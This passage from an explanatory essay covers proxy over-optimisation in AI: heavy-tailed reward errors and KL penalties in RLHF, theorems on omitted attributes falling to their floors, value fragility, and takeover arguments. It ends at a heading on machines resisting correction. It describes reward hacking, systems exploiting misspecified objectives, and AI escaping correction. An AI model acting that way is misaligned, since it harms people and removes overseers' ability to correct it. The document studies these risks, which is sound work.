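Earlier work had found the weak case for a light-tailed goal and an independent, heavy-tailed discrepancy. For the strong case, Majka and El-Mhamdi use a goal that is never negative and a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be large when the goal is small. The highest scores then come from options with almost no value, and the expected goal falls to zero. It falls faster as the threshold rises if the discrepancy has a lighter tail, but a lighter tail also means that fewer options clear a given threshold. Once the share of options selected is small, halving it roughly halves the expected goal for every tail in their example.

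Thick tails are not even necessary for harm. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats questions that have right and wrong answers, with normally distributed scores for each. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers spread more widely. The best wrong answer then catches up with the best right one at roughly

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

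draws. If right answers average one point more and the spreads are 1 and 1.25, that happens at about 3,000 draws. If the spreads are 1 and 1.5, it happens at about seven. The jointly normal case escapes this because its errors spread equally widely at every level of the goal. In one simulated failure of this kind, Gui and colleagues found that the scores still had a ranking accuracy of 83 per cent, so a measure can pass an ordinary accuracy test and fail under selection.

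### Why staying close to the original model may not help

Developers know that their measures contain errors, and a common precaution is to penalise a model for straying from where it started. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict people's ratings, and then train a language model to earn high reward. From the reward they subtract a multiple of the *KL divergence*,

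D = Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

where π₀(x) is the probability that the original model writes the text x, and π(x) is the probability that the trained model does. D is zero if the two models behave identically.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can behave like the original almost all the time but, with a small probability c/t, write something whose reward exceeds t. This adds about c or more to the average reward, however rare the event is. Suppose c is 10 and the original model earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³. The divergence from the original model is then about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000, so the penalty almost disappears. With a light tail, such as a probability of e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

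Kwa and colleagues use the name *catastrophic Goodhart* for the result that reward can grow without limit while the model is no more useful than the original. The name overstates the result, since users are left with roughly the model they had before. The result holds when true usefulness is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier write-up of the work, states that if usefulness is heavy-tailed, there are no guarantees and it could fall without limit. The proof shows that models with very high reward and no gain in usefulness exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training would increase reward and divergence from the original model together, which could still improve the model.

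A different penalty may work better. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with *Rényi divergence*, which gives much more weight to outputs that have become far more common than before. In the example with probability 1/t³, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 for t = 1,000 and 18.4 for t = 1,000,000, so the rarer trick gets a larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence also limits how far the reward can rise, for a family of heavy tails that are thinner than power laws. Limiting the reward doesn't guarantee that it reflects anything useful, but in their experiments the reward tracked true quality better than under the KL penalty.

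Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, using two openly available models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by another language model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's rewards for random strings. Starling's rewards for random strings were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings that earn unusually high reward. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have produced a divergence of about 13 but raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The evidence therefore favours light tails, at least in these two models.

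If errors were light-tailed and independent of usefulness, usefulness would grow without limit as developers relaxed the penalty. Yet experiments had already found over-optimisation in reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because the errors depend on usefulness. They give an example without heavy tails. Usefulness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Options within one point of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The errors average zero at every level of usefulness, but the highest scores come from mediocre options, so expected usefulness falls back to average as optimisation gets stronger.

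### Measuring errors without knowing the goal

Whether a proxy is safe to optimise thus depends on how large its rarest errors are and which options have them. Measuring an error requires subtracting the goal from the score, but people use a proxy because they cannot compute the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi write that in real settings people have "access to neither the goal nor the discrepancy". Kwa and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the tail of the reward itself. A light-tailed reward is good evidence of light-tailed errors, but it does not show whether the errors depend on the goal.

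Researchers can check mathematics answers and computer code, so they can measure the goal on a sample of them. Gui and colleagues did this with several reward models, testing whether the highest-ranked answers were correct less often than average. They found that such failures in the tail were rare and occurred only in code generation. The test requires answers already known to be correct or incorrect.

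Even then, the sample must be as large as the search. Best-of-N depends mostly on the top 1/N of the ranking, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite sample can rule out a downturn when the search is larger than the sample. If one option in a million has a disastrous error, a team that checks a thousand options has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing it, while a search through a billion will find about a thousand such options. For something like fair triage, there are no known correct answers to sample, so the team would have to rely on people's judgements of the outcomes, which are another proxy.

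## What happens to the things an objective leaves out?

In the examples so far, a proxy's error varied from one option to the next, partly by chance. A proxy can also be wrong because it leaves something out, as an accurate bottle count leaves out the river. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned Russell's warning about uncounted variables into a mathematical model. With it, we can work out when the warning comes true and when the result is worse than doing nothing.

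### A fixed budget and two missing attributes

The model represents each state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each *attribute* that people care about. More of any attribute is better. A *utility function* U, which is assumed to exist, combines the numbers into one measure of how well a state serves people's intended values. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if its resource use relative to the budget, C(s), is at most zero. Increasing any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute has a *floor*, the lowest value it can take. The designers can't list everything they care about, so their proxy counts only some attributes. The system then changes the world step by step, always within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

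Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers have the system maximise only revenue and engagement quality. Utility is the sum of all four attributes. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

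A site that shows posts in chronological or random order would start with plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose it starts with 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement quality and 6 for each of the others, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the proxy is the sum of the two attributes it counts. The system might then take this path:

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
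|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.7 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 13.4 | 18 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every step, while utility rises from 18 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. No feasible state has a utility above 20, so the system briefly gives the designers the best possible outcome, even though it ignores half of what they want. It continues past that point because nothing in the proxy indicates that utility has peaked.

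Utility turns down because the terms of the trade get worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility that a little more of it adds, divided by what that little costs:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

With a sum of squares as the budget, this is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity, so giving up a little diversity allows a gain in revenue twice as large. When revenue is at 7 and diversity is at 1, the gain is only a seventh of what is given up. In the last row of the table, the system gives up two points of diversity and well-being for 0.14 points of proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their version of the example, and utility ended below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy counted.

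### Why the uncounted attributes end at their floors

Diversity and well-being both end at zero because the system can raise its proxy score by taking resources from them. Suppose it settled on a final state in which well-being was still above its floor. Every attribute uses some of the limited resources, so lowering well-being slightly would free some of them, and the proxy score wouldn't change because the proxy doesn't count well-being. Using the freed resources to increase revenue would then raise the score, so the original state couldn't have been the proxy's maximum. The same reasoning applies to every uncounted attribute. If the optimisation converges, it therefore converges to a state in which all of them are at their floors.

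The proof assumes that a proxy's score always rises with more of what it counts, but not that people care about those things. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the result therefore extends to proxies that are only correlated with what people want. If a school cares only about what its pupils understand but maximises their test scores, then understanding is an uncounted attribute. Where the two compete for lesson time, maximising scores pushes understanding down to its lowest possible level.

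Lowering an attribute does not always free resources, though. Exhausted workers make fewer bottles, so a factory that maximises bottles has to let them rest up to a point. This cannot happen in the model, where one attribute can always be lowered without changing the others. Without that assumption, the system would keep its workers only as rested as production requires. That would give the workers some protection, unless machines replaced them, but it would not protect the river.

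Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and note that the final state may not even be suboptimal. People may lose hardly anything if they care very little about the uncounted attributes or if the floors are high. Concluding that people are worse off because everything uncounted ends at its floor therefore requires a further premise, and the rest of the dispute is about which premise to use.

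### The over-optimisation theorem

In the recommendation example, the damage stops at 14.1. The example cannot show much worse damage because its budget is a sum of squares, so a well-being of −5 uses as much of the budget as +5. The example therefore fits the model only while the attributes stay at zero or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further.

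An example of Neth's is easier to extend. It has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the system ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at zero, so utility is 4.25. If beauty can fall as low as −100, the budget allows happiness to rise to 4.32, and lowering beauty further could not raise it beyond that. The system lowers beauty to −100 to gain 0.07 in happiness, and utility falls to about −96.

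The theorem generalises this. Pick any level of utility u, however terrible. Full optimisation of a proxy that omits at least one attribute will end no higher than u, on two conditions:

- *Compactness*: for every level u, the set of states that are affordable and have a utility of at least u, written {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}, is compact. A set of this kind is compact if it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. So if one moves far enough from any starting point, the world becomes either unaffordable or worse than u.
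- *A low enough floor*: at least one uncounted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on u and on the proxy.

The proof resembles the previous one. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states with a utility of at least u has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, we can lower an uncounted attribute of that state a little and use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute. The new state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state with a utility of at least u, so the maximum of the proxy must lie among the states with a utility below u.

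Compactness fails when attributes trade at a constant rate. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and utility is x + 2y. A proxy that counts only y is harmless, because each added unit of y takes away one unit of x, which is worth half as much. Even if the system drives x down to −100, people gain, with a utility of 110. A proxy that counts only x would ruin them, with a utility of −95 if y falls to −100. So without compactness, the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold for some incomplete proxies, but it may still hold for others.

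Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical conditions, compactness holds if the sensitivity of every attribute falls towards zero as the attribute grows. This means each further unit is worth less or takes more resources to produce than the one before. Many goods are like this. For example, a website's first million in revenue may keep it running, but its hundredth million does much less for anybody.

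### Too weak and too strong

Neth accepts the theorem but doubts that it explains why maximising a proxy does harm. One objection is that the theorem only shows that optimisation would be ruinous if some floor were low enough, and in the actual world it might not be. In the happiness example with floors at zero, compactness holds. A world that starts with 3 of each attribute goes from a utility of 6 to 4.25, so people lose. A world that starts with 2 of each goes from 4 to 4.25, so they gain a little. Both cases have the same budget, proxy and utility function, and compactness holds in both, so it doesn't determine whether people lose or gain.

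Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower bound. Suppose every state has a utility of at least zero. Then the set in the definition contains every state that the resource constraint allows. Because the definition ignores the floors on the attributes, these states extend downwards without end, so the set is not compact. This is a serious restriction, since many people would say there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth adds that unbounded utilities also cause problems in decisions under uncertainty.

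He shows that the pattern survives without compactness. Replace the utility x + y by

σ(x + y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which ranks every state exactly as before but always lies between 0 and 1. The proxy still pushes the world into a corner that is worse than the best affordable state. The objection succeeds, I.e. compactness is not what produces the rise and fall. But the size of the loss has changed a good deal: utility ends at 0.986, when the best affordable state would give 0.999. Once utility has a lower bound, nothing can be "arbitrarily bad", and anyone who wants to call the outcome a catastrophe has to argue that the state at the floor is close to the worst.

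### Balance in place of compactness

Neth proposes two other premises. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if at least one uncounted attribute is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest possible utility. A proxy that converges leaves all uncounted attributes at their floors, so it cannot reach a best state if Minimal Balance holds. Neth compares the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where a settlement that gives nothing to any absent party is unlikely to be the best one. The recommendation example satisfies Minimal Balance because its best state has 5 of each attribute.

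An AI that misses the best possible state may still leave people better off than they were, so *Actual Balance* compares the outcome with the present. It holds if some attribute that the proxy leaves out is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present state. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than if they had never started the system. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because a best state is at least as good as the present one and so cannot have that attribute at its floor.

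We can check Actual Balance on the website by setting well-being to zero. The squares of the other three attributes can still total 100, and their sum is largest when they are equal, at about 5.77 each. Utility is then at most 17.3, which is below the starting 18, so the condition holds. A site that started at 17 would fail it, but optimizing the proxy would still leave its users worse off, because the proxy sends both uncounted attributes to zero, where utility is at most 14.1. Actual Balance is therefore stricter than it needs to be. It is enough for the present state to be better than every feasible state with *all* the uncounted attributes at their floors. A site that starts with 3 of everything, for a utility of 12, fails even this weaker condition, and its users would gain.

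These conditions also require less of the utility function. Compactness requires numerically meaningful utilities, at least up to a choice of zero and unit. Actual Balance needs only an ordering of states from better to worse, which Neth says need not be complete. Minimal Balance requires only that some states count as best. Both are therefore easier to accept for anyone who doubts that people's values add up to a single number.

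The drawback is that someone has to defend the premise, Actual Balance, for each objective. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. He thinks it plausible that no quantity of papers would make up for their having as little significance as possible. An objective that omits breathable air clearly satisfies Actual Balance, while one that omits the colour of the buses probably doesn't. Neth appeals to the idea that the world as it stands is at least somewhat well-rounded. This seems reasonable for objectives with a very wide reach, because the more a system can change, the more likely it is that its designers left out something important.

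### What the loss amounts to

Neth measures the loss in two ways. The *ideal proxy loss* is the highest utility attainable with the available resources minus the utility at the proxy's maximum. The *actual proxy loss* is the present utility minus the utility at the proxy's maximum. For the website that starts at a utility of 18, these are about 5.9 and 3.9. For the one that starts at 12, the ideal loss is still 5.9, but the actual loss is −2.1, which is a gain. Measuring everything and maximising true utility is worthwhile if doing so uses up less utility than the ideal loss.

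Adding the missing attributes to the proxy helps at every step in this example. The final utility is 10 when the proxy counts one attribute, 14.1 when it counts two, 17.3 when it counts three, and 20 when it counts all four. But counting three still leaves utility below its starting value of 18, and where floors are very low, the over-optimisation theorem applies even if only one attribute is omitted. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) think it is unclear whether people could easily avoid scenarios of this kind. They also note the close connection with principal–agent models in economics, in which an employer rewards what can be measured and the worker concentrates on that. Economists, however, usually study workers who have limited energy and other reasons to behave well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system has no such limit or reasons,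 though they also propose remedies that limit what it may change or let people revise its objective.

### What remains unproved

These results describe where optimisation ends, but not how quickly it gets there. On the path in the table, a system that reaches 94 per cent of the highest possible proxy score leaves the designers as well off as they were at the start. At 99 per cent, utility has fallen to 16, and it falls almost two points further over the last 1 per cent. A real system might stop well short of the maximum, because its hardware is limited or the final gains aren't worth the trouble. But it might also do its damage early. The model puts almost no restriction on the path, so a system could wreck an uncounted attribute at once for a tiny gain in the proxy. Neth acknowledges that claims about the short run would require stronger assumptions about how the optimisation proceeds.

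The model also assumes that the system knows exactly what each change will do. Neth sketches an extension in which each number is an attribute's expected value, and the same proofs still hold. But expected values don't show how attributes vary together. Suppose two plans each give diversity and well-being an even chance of being 10 or 0. Under the first plan, the two are always equal, so half the time both are 0. Under the second, exactly one of them is always 10. The expected values are the same, so the extended model must treat the plans as equally good, even though many people would disagree.

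The model also includes no actors besides the AI. In reality, rival firms, regulators or accidents might stop an attribute that the objective omits from falling to its minimum, or might make it fall there sooner. Neth thinks it unwise to count on such interference to help.

Finally, the theorems apply only when the proxy leaves something out. A proxy may instead count every attribute but get their relative importance wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies that case with a model of the same type.

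## How close to human values does an objective have to be?

The *fragility of value* is the claim, from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), that strongly optimising slightly wrong values destroys most of what people care about. On this view, human values are like a telephone number, where one wrong digit reaches a stranger. If they are instead more like a recipe, which still makes a meal with slightly too little salt, an objective that only approximates them might still be close enough.

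### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky argues that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morals in detail, and the standards people use to revise them. He doesn't require the future to look human, and would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand. But he thinks such a future will not come about by itself, because only something that already values it would work towards it.

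Yudkowsky's best-known example is a mind with almost every human value except boredom. It finds one superb experience and replays it forever. Such a mind would still try new things at first, since one of them might beat the best so far, but it would eventually stop. Suppose it has room for a million experiences, the quality of each new one is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the objective is their total quality. If it tries a fixed number of new experiences and then repeats the best, it should try about 1,400. It then spends the other 998,600 on a single experience and scores 99.9 per cent of the maximum. People want novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky considers this a peculiarity of human evolution that most optimisers would not share.

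Yudkowsky gives two similar cases. A mind might value the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not the discovery or the help, and so arrange to have only the feelings. Or it might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be.

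Whether omitting one value can ruin the future depends on how values combine. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. If nine factors are at 1 and the tenth is at 0, their average is 0.9 but their product is 0. Ten factors at 0.9 each give a product of about 0.35. If values add up instead, losing one of ten equally important ones removes a tenth of the total. Yudkowsky's examples of leaving out boredom or consciousness are persuasive to the extent that these two seem to multiply the worth of everything else.

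The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* that some of his friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a simulation. On Yudkowsky's account, acting on those friends' values would destroy nearly everything worth having.

### Missing values and slightly wrong ones

All these examples leave something out completely. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with observing that this is a rather special way of being slightly wrong. Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim. He writes that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to "mutate" it, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly.

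Carlsmith says extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for this that he has seen. If an AI's values differ slightly from human values and the two stop agreeing at the extremes, the option the AI ranks highest may be no better by human values than one picked at random. Most people see no value in a random arrangement of matter, so that outcome would be worthless to them. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. The results on heavy and light tails showed that the agreement sometimes holds.

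The broader claim also requires a way to measure "slightly". Changing one byte of the specification might turn a plus into a minus and make the AI produce misery, or it might alter the last decimal place of a weight, which nobody would notice. In a discussion of Grace's work, alignment researcher John Wentworth said that two descriptions that seem similar to a person may be far apart in a machine's representation of the world, and that nobody knows which measure of distance is relevant.

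### Three states out of four

Cross and colleagues fix a measure of closeness and ask what can still go wrong. In their model, people assign a value f(x) to each state x of the world. Researchers train an agent, which ends up with its own value function g. They can't make g equal to f, but they can guarantee that g passes some test of similarity. Any g that passes is called a proxy. The researchers then let the agent optimise the world.

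The agent starts from a probability distribution p over states and shifts probability towards states that score highly on g. The more optimising power k it has, the higher the expected score, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up on states with scores close to the maximum. One example is the *Boltzmann optimiser*, which makes

probability of x proportional to p(x) × e^(k × g(x))

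The agent's value function g is *η-catastrophic* if expected human value ends up at η or below as k grows, whatever the starting distribution and whichever optimiser the agent uses. It is *catastrophic* if η is the lowest human value of any state. This definition is demanding, because g doesn't meet it if even one optimiser keeps expected human value above η. But "catastrophic" is relative to the states in the model, so if the worst thing a ticket machine can do is print in the wrong colour, doing so counts as a catastrophe.

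The simplest test limits the share of states on which f and g may differ. Cross and colleagues apply it to an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. A needless turn delays a train, and the trains collide if both turn.

| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
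| Both turn and collide | 0 | 1 |

The agent assigns exactly the same values as people do to three out of four states, but it values the crash most. It would still pass a test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the states.

How soon this matters depends on how hard the agent optimises. Suppose the agent is a Boltzmann optimiser, a crash starts with a probability of one in a million, and the other three states are equally likely.

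| Optimising power k | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The agent serves people increasingly well up to k = 50, and there is almost no sign in its record of what happens at k = 200. The paper's theorems concern only the limit, so they don't show whether a real system would ever get that far.

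If people consider no state perfect, meaning that f is below 1 everywhere, one wrong state is always enough. A test can then exclude every catastrophic g only by requiring agreement on every single state. With ten switches there are 1,024 states, and with twenty there are over a million. If people consider some states perfect, the test can be more lenient. Suppose 30 states out of 100 are perfect. Any perfect state that the agent also scores at 1 is one that some optimiser would choose, so a catastrophic g must get all 30 of them wrong, and the worst state as well. (A g that gets only the worst state wrong is still not safe. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with all states equally likely would end up there one time in 31.)

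### The thin spike

Exact numerical agreement is a demanding requirement, and states of the world vary continuously. Cross and colleagues therefore also describe each state by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. In this version, value functions are continuous and must reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. For a randomly drawn state, the probability that human values f and the objective g differ by more than a tolerance α must be below β. However small α and β are, and whatever people value, some catastrophic g meets this requirement.

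We can build such an objective from a copy of f. We pick a state b that people consider the worst, raise its score to 1, and let the score drop back to the human value within a tiny distance. We then lower the rest of the copy slightly, by no more than α, so that b is the only maximum. If no other state scores 0, we add an equally narrow dip to 0 somewhere else. The result differs from f by more than α only inside the spike at b and the dip, and we can make both thin enough to satisfy any β. A strong enough optimiser will still end up at b.

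Random testing will probably miss such a spike, even a wide one. In a world described by ten numbers, a spike that covers a tenth of each number's range fills only one ten-billionth of the total volume. Testers who knew the worst state could check the objective there. If it were the only worst state, this check would rule out complete catastrophe, but other functions would still pass and lead to states almost as bad.

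A stricter kind of closeness does protect people. Suppose f and g never differ by more than ε at *any* state. Let a be the state the agent likes best and h the state people like best. Then

f(a) ≥ g(a) − ε ≥ g(h) − ε ≥ f(h) − 2ε

so people lose at most 2ε. If the agent's scores are always within 0.01 of the human ones, the outcome is within 0.02 of the best possible. Values are not fragile to errors that are small everywhere. The difficulty is that a large error at a single untested state would void the guarantee, and nobody can test every state of the world.

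### All the right attributes, wrongly weighed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed what happens when an objective omits an attribute that people care about. Cross and colleagues assume that the objective omits none, so the agent's score rises with every such attribute, but the agent may trade the attributes against one another at different rates than people would. They call such an objective a *trade-off proxy*.

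An agent with a trade-off proxy ends on the *efficient* or *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If the range of possible states is bounded, then for every point on the frontier, including the one people like least, there is a trade-off proxy that leads the agent there. For example, an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction could end up buying the cheapest ingredients and serving as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction from them.

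The outcome can be the worst in the whole range, and not just the worst on the frontier, only if the range has an unusual shape. It must contain a point that is neither better on every attribute nor worse on every attribute than any other point. Cross and colleagues call this possible but "not terribly natural".

The theorem puts no limit on how wrong the weights may be. In the recommendation website example, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and utility is the sum of the attributes. Suppose the agent's objective is also a sum of the attributes but gives too much weight to revenue.

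| Weight on revenue (others have 1) | Final utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 |
| 1.1 | 19.98 |
| 2 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.03 |

In this example, modest errors in the weight have little effect on utility. An error of 10 per cent loses a thousandth of the utility, and doubling the weight loses about a twentieth. The designers would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to get near the worst point of the frontier, which has a utility of 10.

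An approximate objective is less reliable if it gets the *shape* of people's preferences wrong. Suppose two goods x and y can add up to at most 10, and people want a balance, with a utility of √x + √y. The best they can do is 5 of each, for a utility of 4.47. An agent that maximises 1.01x + y values the goods almost equally, but it produces 10 of x and none of y, for a utility of 3.16. Although the weights are nearly right, the objective wrongly assumes a constant exchange rate between the two goods.

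### Does training produce such objectives?

Cross and colleagues emphasise that all of these proofs show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They describe the spiked function as unnatural, and expect that if the test is strong, the most natural functions that pass it will serve people well.

Estimating how likely training is to produce a bad proxy would require a probability distribution over the value functions that might result. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, and a copy of human values with a spike added at the worst point looks more complicated than the copy alone. But a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, and Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes. The estimate would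 have to be based on knowledge of how training behaves in practice.

Grace observes in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) that the usual examples of fragility involve a person writing out a definition of the good and forgetting consciousness, which is like describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A system that has learned from pictures doesn't make this sort of mistake. Its model of a face is imperfect, but the faces it generates usually look convincing, even though nobody gave it a full specification. Grace guesses that learned values would be imperfect in a similar way, and therefore much less likely to destroy everything of worth than values that someone wrote down.

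The comparison has a weakness, because a program that generates faces produces typical ones, whereas an optimiser looks for the highest score. A program using a function with a thin spike would still generate excellent faces nearly all the time. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the relevant image is the one a system rates as the *most* facelike, and that he was still waiting for one that looked human. A commenter on Grace's essay quoted researchers who got noise and meaningless patterns when they adjusted a picture to make an image network respond as strongly as possible. Grace's example is therefore good evidence about systems that imitate what people value, but much weaker evidence about systems that maximise a learned score.

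In a published review of Grace's essay, the reviewer complained that both sides were arguing about an incomplete question. The reviewer argued that fragility measures how much the outcome changes when the motives of whoever is steering change, given a particular way in which events unfold. Two people may therefore agree about how flawed an objective is but disagree about whether value is fragile, because the one who says it is imagines a maximiser that takes control overnight, while the other imagines many systems that are introduced gradually and corrected along the way. The same flawed objective also has different effects in a maximiser and in a quantilizer, a system designed to optimise less.

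### Extreme optimisation and undivided power

Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024) examines what else must be true for fragile values to make a powerful AI dangerous. The AI probably has to optimise to an extreme degree. This is hard to see in the paper-clip example, because paper clips are so far from human values that even a half-hearted paper-clip maker produces very little that people want. Carlsmith suggests a closer case, an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd versions of those concepts. It is far less clear how hard such a system would have to optimise before its conduct departed radically from what people want. He also leaves open whether capable agents will maximise a single function of outcomes at all. An agent might also follow rules about how to act, or care only about the near future.

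The other large premise is that the AI holds undivided power. Grace argued that if an AI takes over suddenly, its errors may become permanent, but if AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep modifying and replacing them. The outcome then depends on whether people's corrections keep pace with the systems' growing influence. She pointed out that many powerful things already have aims that differ from most people's, such as corporations and political competition, and that law and social pressure keep them roughly in check. She did not find it obvious that imperfect AI would make this worse. Her critics answered that those checks work because no actor today is much stronger than all the others combined.

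Dividing power among several AI systems might not help either. Carlsmith imagines three systems that split the universe, with one maximising paper clips in its part, another staples and the third thumbtacks. The result is a mixture of office supplies. He reports a common intuition that a balance of power would lead to something better, perhaps because rivals have to accommodate one another, but he has not found a strong argument for it.

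Carlsmith notes that the extremal Goodhart argument applies to differences between humans as much as to differences between humans and machines, so if any small difference in values were ruinous, people would also have to fear one another. For example, two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each regard the other's ideal universe as worthless. He regards the idea that people would converge if they reflected for long enough as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He still thinks that many humans given unlimited power would create a far better universe than one full of paper clips. If that is right, some differences in values are survivable even under strong optimisation, and anyone who argues that value is fragile needs to explain which ones are not.

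### Values that modest resources can satisfy

Some values are clearly not fragile. Carlsmith gives the example of two goals, "make at least one paperclip" and "maximise paperclips". A world that fully satisfies the second also satisfies the first. Similarly, a universe of paperclips contains no suffering, so it meets the main concern of people who most want to prevent suffering.

A powerful system can also accommodate people more easily if a modest amount of resources can largely satisfy their values. Suppose an AI divides all available resources between its own project and human welfare. Its score is the share it keeps plus a small weight w times the degree to which it satisfies human values. If people could have everything they want with a thousandth of the resources, the AI gives it to them whenever w is above 0.001. If human satisfaction instead rises in proportion to resources, the AI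 gives people nothing unless w is above 1, so a slight concern for them has no effect.

Which case is more realistic is partly a moral question. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, call a moral view *easygoing* if it counts many different futures as close to the best one, and *fussy* if it counts few. They find it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible easygoing view. For a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible, a future that uses a thousandth of the available resources well achieves about a thousandth of what it could. But a future can fall far short of the best possible one and still be excellent. Grace suspects that people might recognise the future produced by a somewhat misaligned AI as a "wondrous utopia", though not the best they could have had.

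Even if an objective gives human welfare only a small weight, it has to define welfare correctly. An AI that sets aside a thousandth of its resources for human welfare, but optimises that share for a slightly wrong definition of welfare, could fill it with repetitions of a single happy moment.

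## Why would the result be a catastrophe and not merely a disappointment?

Most badly chosen targets do limited harm, because somebody notices and changes them. Take the triage rule that gave the free bed to the wrong patient, at a cost of 14 extra lives in every 100 such cases. If a hospital meets one such case a week and its doctors need ten weeks to spot the problem and replace the rule, the mistake costs one or two lives. In general,

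total harm = harm per case × cases per week × number of places × weeks until people correct the rule

If 5,000 hospitals use the same software, it causes about 7,000 deaths in the same ten weeks. Faster software also gets through more cases before anybody can react. But however far or fast the harm spreads, it stops once people change the rule. A *catastrophe* here means a loss that is both very large and impossible to recover from, so something must also prevent repair. The damage may be irreversible in itself, as when a species dies out. Or people may lose the ability to correct the system, which is worse, because every later error then goes uncorrected too.

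An irreversible loss has to happen only once, so small risks add up. If the chance of a permanent loss were one in 1,000 each year, the chance over a thousand years would be 63 per cent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, consider the chance of an alignment failure over thousands of years and doubt that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself.

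### Why a machine might resist correction

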